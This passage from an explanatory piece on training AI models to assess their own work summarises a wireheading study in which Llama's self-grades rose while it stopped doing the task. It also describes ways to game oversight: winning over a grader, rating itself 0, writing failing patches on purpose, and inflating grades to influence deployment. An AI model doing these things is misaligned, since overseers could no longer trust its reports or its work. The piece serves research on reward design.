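A developer who sees large gaps might train the model to reduce them. Suppose a model rates a patch 9, the grader gives it 4, and its true quality is 4. The model can remove the gap in three ways:

| What the model does | Self-assessment | Grade | True quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Improves the patch | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
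| Lowers its self-rating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wins over the grader | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

All three earn the same reward, although only one improves the patch and one leaves the overseer worse off. A lower self-rating is an improvement if it is more accurate, but the model may only have learned to predict the grader's judgments, including the mistaken ones. If the developer penalises only positive gaps, a model can avoid the penalty by always rating itself 0.

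Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested a more direct link between self-assessment and reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

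- Control: the model did the task, and its reward was an outside score.
- Honest: the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was its reward.

Because the Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, the difference between them shows the effect of tying the grade to the reward. On summaries, self-grades exceeded outside scores by an average of about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama mostly stopped doing the task in the Selfgrade condition. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition.

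Inflation was smaller on tasks with clearer right and wrong answers. It was about 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic in the Honest condition. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

The 0.55 in the Honest condition probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, which used the same score.

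The experiment rewarded high self-grades, not small gaps, so it doesn't show which of the three ways a model would use to close a gap. It does show that a self-assessment can stop being informative once it affects the reward. Africa and Ting warn that separating self-assessment from reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether developers deploy them.

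A developer who wants better self-assessments can reward them for matching the hidden tests instead of the grader. If a patch has a probability p of passing and the model states a confidence of c, its expected Brier score is:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when the model states the true probability. The second is zero when the patch is certain to fail, so a model could also lower its score by deliberately writing a patch that will fail and predicting its failure. The developer therefore needs a larger, separate reward for good work. Keeping one grader and some of the hidden tests out of training would also show whether the model had learned to exploit the training grader. If it had, its grades from that grader would rise, but its results with the held-out grader and tests would not.
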